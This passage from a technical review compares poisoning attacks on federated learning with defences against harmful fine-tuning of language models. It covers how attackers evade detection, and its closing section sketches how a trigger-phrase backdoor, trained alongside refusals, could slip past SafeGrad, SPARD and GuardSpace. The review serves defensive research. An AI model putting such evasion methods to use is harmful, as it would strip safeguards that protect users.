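The result for FLTrust is surprising, since an update nearly perpendicular to the server's own should get almost no weight. The loss of signal near convergence may explain this. Suppose a round has 120 honest clients with an average trust score of only 0.02, and 24 fake clients with a score of 0.01 each. The fake clients then hold 9% of the total trust and can move the model by almost 0.09 times the length of the server's update. In rounds where their cosine is negative, they get no weight, so their updates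 are ignored but never reversed. To stop the drift, honest clients' updates would have to counteract it.

Xie and colleagues tested a defense in which a server that knows about PoisonedFL shortens the total change over the whole run to a sensible length. This reduced the error rate but left it high. Suppose honest training moves the model by (10, 0) and the attack adds (0, 90). Rescaling the total, (10, 90), to length 10 gives (1.1, 9.9), which still points almost entirely in the attacker's direction.

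The server could also look for clients whose signs never change. At first this identified the fake clients accurately, because honest updates vary from round to round. But detection failed completely once the attackers randomly reversed more than about 8% of their signs in each round, and the attack still ruined the model. Looking for clients that resemble one another within a round failed similarly when the attackers added enough noise. Both checks also need a history of each client, as FoolsGold does.

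The number of fake clients matters more. When 5% of clients were fake instead of 20%, MultiKrum and FLAME still protected the CIFAR-10 model, but the other defences failed. Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker can run many fake phones on one laptop. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that an operator would prevent this before deploying federated learning, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether account checks would keep fake clients out.

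### Updates inside the trusted region

PoisonedFL ignores the honest direction, but an attacker can instead follow it closely enough to pass as honest. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, point out that most defences define a region of acceptable updates, and that an attacker can do harm with updates inside that region.

Suppose a server accepts any update within 60 degrees of a reference direction. Attackers who all send updates at 59 degrees, on the same side, turn the combined update towards that side. If the server bases its next reference on the combined update, the range of accepted directions turns too, and the attackers can turn the update further in the next round.

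Their attack estimates the centre of the region from the server's previous update. It keeps each malicious update at or above a minimum cosine similarity with that centre and a minimum distance from it, then alters some of the signs. They tested it with 1,000 clients on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and 3,400 on Fashion-MNIST. A tenth of the clients took part in each of 2,000 rounds. RoseAgg, in the table below, is a 2024 defence against colluding clients.

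| Defence | Digits, error rate | Fashion-MNIST, error rate | CIFAR-10, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 87.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Robust learning rate | 72.1% | 36.2% | 90.0% |
| SignGuard | 7.9% | 17.2% | 79.3% |
| MultiKrum | 13.5% | 12.6% | 45.6% |
| FLAME | 1.7% | 10.6% | 17.9% |
| RoseAgg | 1.9% | 12.2% | 19.9% |

The two defences that rely on signs, SignGuard and the robust learning rate, failed on CIFAR-10. SignGuard checks only what share of the parameters have each sign, not which ones.

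FLAME and RoseAgg largely withstood the attack. FLAME's error rate on CIFAR-10 was only about three percentage points higher than under most of the older attacks. But FedPerturb, an older attack that changes a small number of selected parameters, raised FLAME's error rate to 76.5% in the same experiments. Choosing FLAME based on the table above would therefore still leave a server vulnerable to FedPerturb.

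Zhao and colleagues say only that fewer than half of the clients were malicious. This makes their results hard to compare with others, because an attack that needs 40% of clients is a much smaller threat than one that needs 5%. They also didn't test FLTrust or a plain norm cap.

### Attackers who never communicate

Most attacks that get past robust rules require the malicious clients to coordinate. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers malware that infects many devices, each of which then acts alone. An infected device has access to its own data and the models the server has sent it, but has no information about the defence or the other clients, infected or not.

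Each infected client trains honestly, then shifts its result in a direction calculated from that result. It uses the size of the model's past changes to estimate how large a shift the server will accept. In the paper's more effective version, the shift points opposite to the client's trained vector, which the paper defines as the complete local model rather than the change since the last round.

If the experiments follow that definition, it would explain how the attackers can coordinate without communicating. The complete models of different clients point in almost the same direction, even when their updates don't, so if two clients each push against their own complete model, they push in almost the same direction.

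In most tests, 20% of clients were malicious. On handwritten digits, accuracy without an attack was 93–95%, and the attack reduced it by the following amounts:

| Defence | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 points |
| SignGuard | 81.2 points |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 points |
| FLAME | 79.2 points |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 points |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 points |
| MultiKrum | 12.5 points |
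| FLTrust | 7.4 points |

With only 5% of clients malicious, the attack broke clipped clustering, SignGuard, FoolsGold and FLAME on this dataset. Clipped clustering, which clips updates and then groups them by similarity, is a different rule from centered clipping, though both are abbreviated CC. Mouri and colleagues didn't test centered clipping, so its resistance to this attack is unknown.

FLTrust did best overall, losing less than nine points on every dataset. A calculation suggests why. Suppose the server's update and every honest update have length 1, have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, and are perpendicular to the model's parameter vector. An attacker adds a push of length 3 towards the origin to an honest update, which increases its length to 3.2 and reduces its cosine with the server's update to 0.09. If 20 of 100 clients do this, plain averaging moves the model towards the origin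 by 0.6. FLTrust shortens the malicious updates and gives them less weight, so the model moves by only about 0.07.

AlignIns should also detect this attack, because the attacker's update has a cosine of −0.95 with the current model, while honest updates have cosines near zero. Mouri and colleagues didn't test AlignIns, however, and an attacker who knew about it would choose another direction.

They recommend FLTrust where the server can collect trusted data, but also say that holding such data violates a basic principle of federated learning. That objection applies only if the data comes from clients, which FLTrust doesn't require. The mix of classes in the root dataset is again the more serious problem. On the Purchase data, accuracy under FLTrust fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the root dataset's bias rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

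### The same defences under different attacks

Mouri and colleagues also tested PoisonedFL, and found it far weaker than Xie and colleagues had. Both papers report results on Fashion-MNIST with fake clients equal to about 20% of the total:

| Defence | Accuracy lost, Xie and colleagues | Accuracy lost, Mouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 70.0 points | 25.4 points |
| Median | 67.1 points | 20.7 points |
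| MultiKrum | 62.5 points | 4.0 points |
| FLAME | 56.0 points | 4.1 points |
| FLTrust | 71.7 points | 2.7 points |

The length of training may explain much of the gap. Mouri and colleagues' test had 40 clients and lasted 250 rounds, while Xie and colleagues' runs on handwritten digits lasted more than 2,000. An attack that relies on many small steps in one direction would get about a tenth as far in 250 rounds as in 2,500. The two studies also used different networks and divided the data differently, so a fair comparison would have to vary only the number of rounds.

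The next table compares error rates on CIFAR-10 under the three new attacks. The XFED rates are calculated from the accuracy without an attack and the drop in accuracy that Mouri and colleagues report. Without an attack, these defences had error rates of 34–38% in the PoisonedFL experiments and 16–20% in those for XFED.

| Defence | PoisonedFL | XFED | Attack from inside the trusted region |
|---|---|---|---|
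| Trimmed mean | 90% | 71% | 90% |
| Median | 90% | 44% | 84% |
| MultiKrum | 90% | 40% | 46% |
| FLAME | 80% | 83% | 18% |
| FLTrust | 89% | 29% | Not tested |
| SignGuard | Not tested | 45% | 79% |

No defence in the table withstood every attack it faced. FLAME and FLTrust each did well against one attack and failed against another, so either would have seemed robust if tested only against the attack it did well against.

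AlignIns isn't in the table because none of the three attack papers tested it. The only evidence for it comes from Xu and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments and the three attack papers also omit two other direction checks, Wang and colleagues' invariant aggregator and Yaldiz and colleagues' client filter.

A defense can perform much worse in other researchers' tests. Huang and colleagues reported that their filter, which combines cosine with two norms, held the success rate of an edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10 to 3.1%. When Xu and colleagues tested the filter against three other backdoor attacks on uneven CIFAR-10 data, the average success rate was 63.1%, compared with 53.6% for plain averaging.

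Against an older attack on overall accuracy, with 20% of clients malicious and uneven data, AlignIns kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 85.0%, while plain averaging fell to 13.0%. This result also calls for caution, because SignGuard did about as well in the same test, at 84.7%, but the attack by Zhao and colleagues later raised SignGuard's error rate on CIFAR-10 to 79.3%.

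## Restricting the direction of language-model fine-tuning, 2024–2026

In a fine-tuning service, a customer supplies example prompts and answers, and a company trains its existing language model further on them (fine-tuning) and hosts the result. The company computes every update itself, so it can change an update's direction before applying it, whereas a federated server has to evaluate updates that other people computed.

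Companies usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data can undo this. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to label film reviews as positive or negative. When 50 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful questions with harmful answers, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful test prompts. With 250 such examples, the rate rose to 53.8%. The model still labelled about 94% of reviews correctly, so testing only that task would not have revealed the problem.

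A short update can be enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far they could move a model's weights before it stopped refusing. They could move Meta's Llama-2-7B 13 times as far in one direction as in the direction that harmful data pushed it. For two other models, the ratios were 44 and 67. A limit on update size that allows ordinary learning may therefore be too loose in the harmful direction.

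A defence based on direction again needs a reference. FLTrust's server used a small clean dataset. In language-model fine-tuning, the company uses either safety examples, typically harmful prompts paired with refusals, or the difference between two versions of the model's weights.

Most of the tests use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. In Yi and colleagues' setup, the change to each matrix has rank at most 8. This already restricts the update's direction, but the rates above show that it doesn't protect refusals.

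### Removing the part that opposes safety

Yi and colleagues' defence, SafeGrad, computes two gradients at each step: g, from the customer's examples, and a, from the safety examples. If g · a is negative, a step that helps the customer's task raises the safety loss. SafeGrad then removes the part of g that lies along a:

g′ = g − (g · a / ‖a‖²) a

Suppose g is (1, −0.5) and the safety gradient a is (0, 1). Their inner product is −0.5, so SafeGrad removes g's component along a, giving g′ = (1, −0.5) + 0.5 · (0, 1) = (1, 0). It then adds a, with a weight that is normally 1, and trains on the sum, (1, 1). If g · a isn't negative, SafeGrad leaves g unchanged before adding a.

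Adding the two original gradients would have given (1, 0.5), which also lowers the safety loss. The projection matters more when the customer's gradient strongly opposes the safety gradient. With g = (1, −2), the plain sum is (1, −1), which raises the safety loss, while SafeGrad still gives (1, 1).

The two gradients were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine was 0.02 when the customer's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Even in the last case, the projection shortens the customer's gradient by only 1.3%. The gradient's small opposing part can still add up over many steps because it keeps pointing the same way, but the projection leaves most of what a harmful example teaches the model unchanged.

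Some of SafeGrad's success probably comes from its safety loss rather than its projection. This loss uses KL divergence to compare the model's probabilities for every possible next word with those of the original model, while an ordinary loss only rewards the words of a set refusal. With 20% harmful data, the harmful-answer rate was 4.4% with SafeGrad's loss and 11.7% with an ordinary one. SafeInstr, an earlier method that mixes safety examples into the customer's data, had a rate of 32.7%. But SafeInstr also weights the safety examples differently from SafeGrad, so the gap between 32.7% and 11.7% can't be attributed to the projection alone.

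The optimiser can also change the gradient's direction after SafeGrad has corrected it. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Suppose the projected gradient is (3, −3) and the safety gradient is (1, 1). A small step against their sum, (4, −2), lowers the safety loss. If AdamW divides the first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, the result is (1, −2), and a small step against that raises the safety loss.

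### A weight difference as the reference

AsFT needs no safety examples. Developers such as Meta often release a model both before and after safety training, and Yang and colleagues use the difference between the two sets of weights, d, as the reference direction. Training then minimises

task loss + λ · ‖part of the weight change at right angles to d‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If d points along (1, 0) and fine-tuning has moved the weights by (0.3, 0.4), the penalty is 0.16λ. The 0.3 costs nothing.

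Yang and colleagues justify this by showing that harmful fine-tuning moves a model almost perpendicular to d, with an average cosine of 0.0006. However, nearly every direction in a space with billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to d. They report a larger cosine, 0.0085, for random directions, but a random vector over Llama-2-7B's seven billion weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. They must have compared something smaller than the full set of weights, which makes the two figures hard to interpret.

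Because updates are nearly perpendicular to d, AsFT may work mainly by limiting their length. If an update's cosine with d is 0.0006, less than a millionth of its squared length lies along d, so penalising the perpendicular part is nearly the same as penalising the whole update. The two penalties could differ more if AsFT treats each layer's weight difference as a matrix that spans many directions, which its projection formula allows.

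In one experiment, Yang and colleagues penalised movement along d instead, and the harmful-answer rate stayed high however strong the penalty was. This seems to support the choice of direction, but the same result would follow if fine-tuning hardly moves the model along d. Penalising the whole weight change, with λ tuned for it, would have been a more informative comparison.

AsFT also puts no penalty on moving backwards along d, towards the version of the model without safety training. Llama-2-7B tolerated limited movement along this line. The measured tolerances are uncertain because the formula for them has its inequality reversed and doesn't specify that the two direction vectors had the same length.

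When a developer hasn't released the earlier version of a model, Yang and colleagues train on harmful data to find a harmful direction, then steer the model away from it. With 10% harmful data and a news-classification task, the average harmful-answer rate was 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for the standard version of the method and 14.8% without a defence.

### Keeping activations unchanged

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restrict the update through its effect on harmful prompts. Their method, GuardSpace, runs several hundred such prompts through the original model and records the vectors that enter each layer, called activations. It then builds a matrix P that removes from any vector the part lying in the space those activations span. The adapted layer computes

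W′x + BAPx

where W′ is frozen and training changes only B and A. For a recorded activation x, Px is zero, so the layer's output stays the same whatever B and A become.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and all the recorded activations have a zero in the third place. P then keeps only the third entry. Fine-tuning can't change the layer's response to (2, 1, 0), but it can change the response to (2, 1, 0.5), because P keeps the 0.5. If every layer that fine-tuning changes has such a matrix, the model processes a recorded prompt exactly as before, at least up to the first word of its answer. Each word it writes produces new activations, which the recorded set may not cover.

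If enforced exactly, this condition may prevent the model from learning anything. Most layers of Llama-2-7B take 4,096 inputs, and every word or word fragment in a prompt supplies one activation vector, so 520 prompts of eight fragments each could span the whole input space. In practice, GuardSpace presumably ignores directions in which the activations are very small. This is plausible because *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations in the same model tend to concentrate in relatively few directions.

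GuardSpace also starts B and A from parts of the original weights that matter little for harmful prompts, but P provides nearly all of the protection. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 10% harmful data, the harmful-answer rate was 56.0% with ordinary LoRA, 52.0% with this starting point alone, 5.2% with P alone and 3.6% with both.

Kim and colleagues tested whether freezing the individual weights that matter most for refusals would work as a defence. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on another task, then averaged its score for harmful answers over direct requests and three jailbreak methods. The score was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% of the weights frozen, and 18.4 with half frozen. When they changed coordinates so that the axes followed the activations on safety examples, freezing 10% of the weights in the new coordinates lowered the score to 14.7. If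 refusals depend on the sum of two weights, freezing one of them doesn't protect the sum, but after a suitable rotation the sum is a single coordinate that the trainer can freeze.

### Correcting the model after a step

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, let the customer's data move the model in any direction and then correct the result. Let θ⁺ be the parameters after an ordinary step on the customer's data, ℓ the loss on a batch of safety examples at that point, and s the gradient of that loss. If ℓ is no higher than a threshold τ, SPARD keeps θ⁺. Otherwise it moves the parameters to

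θ⁺ − αs, with α = min((ℓ − τ)/‖s‖², c)

where c limits the size of the correction. To first order, moving by −αs lowers the safety loss by α‖s‖², so the first value in the brackets is just enough to bring it down to τ. For example, if ℓ is 0.5, τ is 0.2 and s is (0, 2), then α is 0.3/4 = 0.075. The correction is (0, −0.15), and it lowers the loss by about 0.3.

With the published settings, the limit probably applies most of the time. Chen and colleagues set c to the learning rate, 0.00005. If the safety loss is 0.3 above the threshold, the full correction is smaller than this only when the length of s exceeds about 77. When s is shorter, SPARD takes an ordinary training step on the safety examples, and the threshold only determines when it does so. Removing the limit cut the average harmful-answer rate from 9.5% to 5.0% but lowered maths accuracy from 85.8% to 81.9%.

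The choice of safety examples had a much larger effect. SPARD picks examples that resemble the customer's data but differ from one another. Chen and colleagues kept the corrective step and varied how the examples were chosen. The average harmful-answer rate was 58.8% with examples unlike the customer's data, 15.9% with random examples, 16.5% with the most similar ones and 9.5% with SPARD's selection. Since the customer's data includes the harmful examples, choosing safety examples similar to that data tends to match them to the attack.

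### Results, and the comparison with a limit on distance

The table gives harmful-answer rates and task accuracy, as percentages, from each method's own paper. The way answers are judged differs between papers, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Lisa, a 2024 method, alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety examples, with a penalty for moving far from an earlier set of weights.

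| Defence and model | No defence | Lisa | The defence | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad, Gemma-3-4B | 49.4 | 32.8 | 4.0 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| SafeGrad, Llama-3-8B | 53.1 | 50.2 | 2.9 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| SafeGrad, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5 | 21.8 | 5.8 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| AsFT, Llama-2-7B | 17.6 | 16.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| AsFT, Llama-3-8B | 73.6 | 19.6 | 15.2 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
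| AsFT, Qwen-2-7B | 49.2 | 27.6 | 5.2 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| AsFT, Gemma-2-9B | 32.0 | 14.7 | 6.0 | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| GuardSpace, Llama-2-7B | 56.0 | 16.0 | 3.6 | 23.8 | 28.0 |
| GuardSpace, Qwen-2-7B | 30.0 | Not given | 3.2 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| GuardSpace, Gemma-2-9B | 50.0 | Not given | 2.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| SPARD, Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.9 | 19.1 | 9.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| SPARD, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 91.4 | 24.2 | 12.1 | 72.3 | 71.2 |

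The SafeGrad rows are averages over shares of harmful data from 5% to 25%. In the other rows the share was 10%, and the SPARD rows are averages over four sources of harmful data. SafeGrad's task was classifying film reviews, AsFT's was sorting news stories by topic, and the last two methods used maths problems.

Of the methods in these papers, Lisa is the closest to a plain limit on distance from the original weights, but it isn't a clean test of one because it also trains on safety examples. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it kept Qwen-2.5-7B about as safe as before fine-tuning (19.1%, compared with 19.0%), but maths accuracy rose only from 77.7% to 78.5%, while undefended training reached 86.8%. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, Lisa learned the task fully but let the harmful-answer rate reach 44.5% when a quarter of the data was harmful. A limit on distance would behave roughly this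 way, blocking both the customer's task and the harm if tight, and neither if loose. None of the papers tested a simple cap or penalty on total distance without safety examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from direction.

SafeGrad performed less well in other researchers' tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, its average harmful-answer rate was 30.2% on Qwen-2.5-7B and 71.8% on LLaMA-3.2-3B. With one source of harmful data, the rate on LLaMA-3.2-3B was 98.4%, compared with 99.8% without a defence. Chen and colleagues used a different task and judge from Yi and colleagues, and a learning rate five times as high. A higher learning rate would weaken SafeGrad in particular, because its projection controls the safety loss only to first order, an approximation that gets worse as steps get longer.

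### Half the data poisoned

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, tested SafeGrad, AsFT, Lisa and four other defences, but not GuardSpace or SPARD, with half of the data harmful. They also proposed their own method, arguing that a good average can hide bad failures. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss by 0.1 on 90 of 100 safety examples and raises it by 0.9 on the other ten. The average change is zero, but the model has become much less likely to give the safe answer to those ten prompts.

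Their method limits the share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than a set amount. In the experiments, at most 5% may rise by more than 0.1. Counting examples gives no usable gradient, since the count jumps as an example crosses the line, so they replace it with a smooth upper limit. Let h be the amount by which this upper limit exceeds the allowed share, let s be its gradient, and let g be the gradient of the customer's task. The model moves in the direction

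−g − λs, with λ = max(0, (κh − s · g)/‖s‖²)

where κ sets how quickly the method corrects a violation. When h is 0, this is SafeGrad's projection: g = (1, −0.5) and s = (0, 1) again give a corrected gradient of (1, 0). When h is positive, the step also includes a correction like SPARD's. When h is negative, the customer's data may raise the safety loss a little.

With their settings, the smooth limit for an example whose loss has risen by x is 1 + 10(x − 0.1), which simplifies to 10x, or zero if that is negative. The method therefore limits the average rise in loss to 0.005, counting any example whose loss fell as zero. This stops improvements on some prompts from offsetting declines on others, but doesn't give extra weight to the worst prompts.

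The table shows the results for maths problems, again as harmful-answer rates and accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Qwen-3.5-4B | Accuracy | Qwen-3.5-9B | Accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoned fine-tuning | 35.0 | 17.0 | 54.6 | 25.0 | 78.6 | 17.5 |
| No defence | 63.7 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 89.4 | 35.5 |
| Lisa | 53.2 | 29.0 | 62.2 | 51.7 | 84.8 | 42.7 |
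| SafeGrad | 49.5 | 54.2 | 61.3 | 31.7 | 82.4 | 35.8 |
| AsFT | 34.8 | 13.8 | 52.9 | 23.5 | 79.6 | 20.5 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 36.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 | 32.5 | 79.4 | 26.8 |

AsFT and the new method both kept all three models about as safe as they were before fine-tuning, but AsFT mostly prevented them from learning the task. With AsFT, two of the models were less accurate after fine-tuning than before, as would be expected if it in effect penalises movement in every direction. SafeGrad let the models learn more than AsFT did but protected their safety less.

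The models were not very safe even before the poisoned fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab first gave each model extra training on answers that a public dataset labels as safe. This raised the harmful-answer rate of the two larger models, from 43.4% to 54.6% for one and from 55.3% to 78.6% for the other, Llama-3.1-8B. A defense that keeps Llama-3.1-8B at its starting level therefore leaves it answering nearly four in five harmful prompts unsafely.

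The new method's advantage didn't extend to the worst prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab used a classifier to estimate the probability that the answer to each prompt was harmful, and reported the 90th percentile of these probabilities for the two Qwen models. On Qwen-3.5-9B with maths problems, it was 0.86 for their method, 0.80 for AsFT and 0.76 for Safe LoRA, an older method that projects the finished weight change onto a safety-related subspace. Safe LoRA scored lowest of the three in all six combinations of Qwen model and task, although two of its differences from the new method were too small to mean much.

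The amount of poison only slightly affected the new method's results. On film reviews, as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%, the method's harmful-answer rate on Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 31.1% to 34.0%, compared with 37.7% to 44.5% for SafeGrad and 42.5% to 54.6% without a defence. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per training step.

### What the safety examples leave out

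All of these methods except AsFT use a set of prompts to determine what to protect. If those prompts cover weapons and fraud but not, say, stalking, an update that makes the model help stalkers may hardly change the safety loss, so the method may not block it. Coverage mattered in GuardSpace's results, where the harmful-answer rate on maths problems fell from 24.8% when P was built from 120 harmful prompts to 4–6% when it was built from more than about 220.

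SPARD's safety examples, harmful training examples and test prompts all come from the same four datasets. Yi and colleagues also took their harmful data and safety examples from a single dataset. These tests are easier for the defenses than real use, where a customer could choose harmful material that the company hadn't anticipated. GuardSpace did well with prompts from three different public collections, which suggests that some protection carries over to unfamiliar requests.

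None of these experiments includes a backdoor, where the model answers harmful questions only if the prompt contains a secret phrase, or an adaptive attacker, who designs the training data to get past the defence. Yang and colleagues report that AsFT held up against two ways of disguising harmful prompts, but these attacks target the finished model rather than its training.

A backdoor would probably be hard to stop with these methods. An attacker could submit each harmful question twice, once with a refusal and once with a secret phrase added and a harmful answer. The refusals would lower the loss on the company's safety examples, which don't contain the phrase. SafeGrad might then detect no conflict between the two gradients, and SPARD's safety loss could stay below its threshold throughout training.

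GuardSpace has a similar gap. *Attack of the Tails* showed how an attacker can hide a backdoor in a weight change that has no effect on ordinary inputs. GuardSpace allows only weight changes that have no effect on known harmful prompts, so it would permit a change that acts only on what the secret phrase adds to the activations. AsFT might resist this attack better because its penalty doesn't depend on any prompts, but the penalty only makes a backdoor harder to train, and an attacker can outweigh it with more examples. The usual measurements would miss the backdoor in every case because the test prompts don't contain the phrase.
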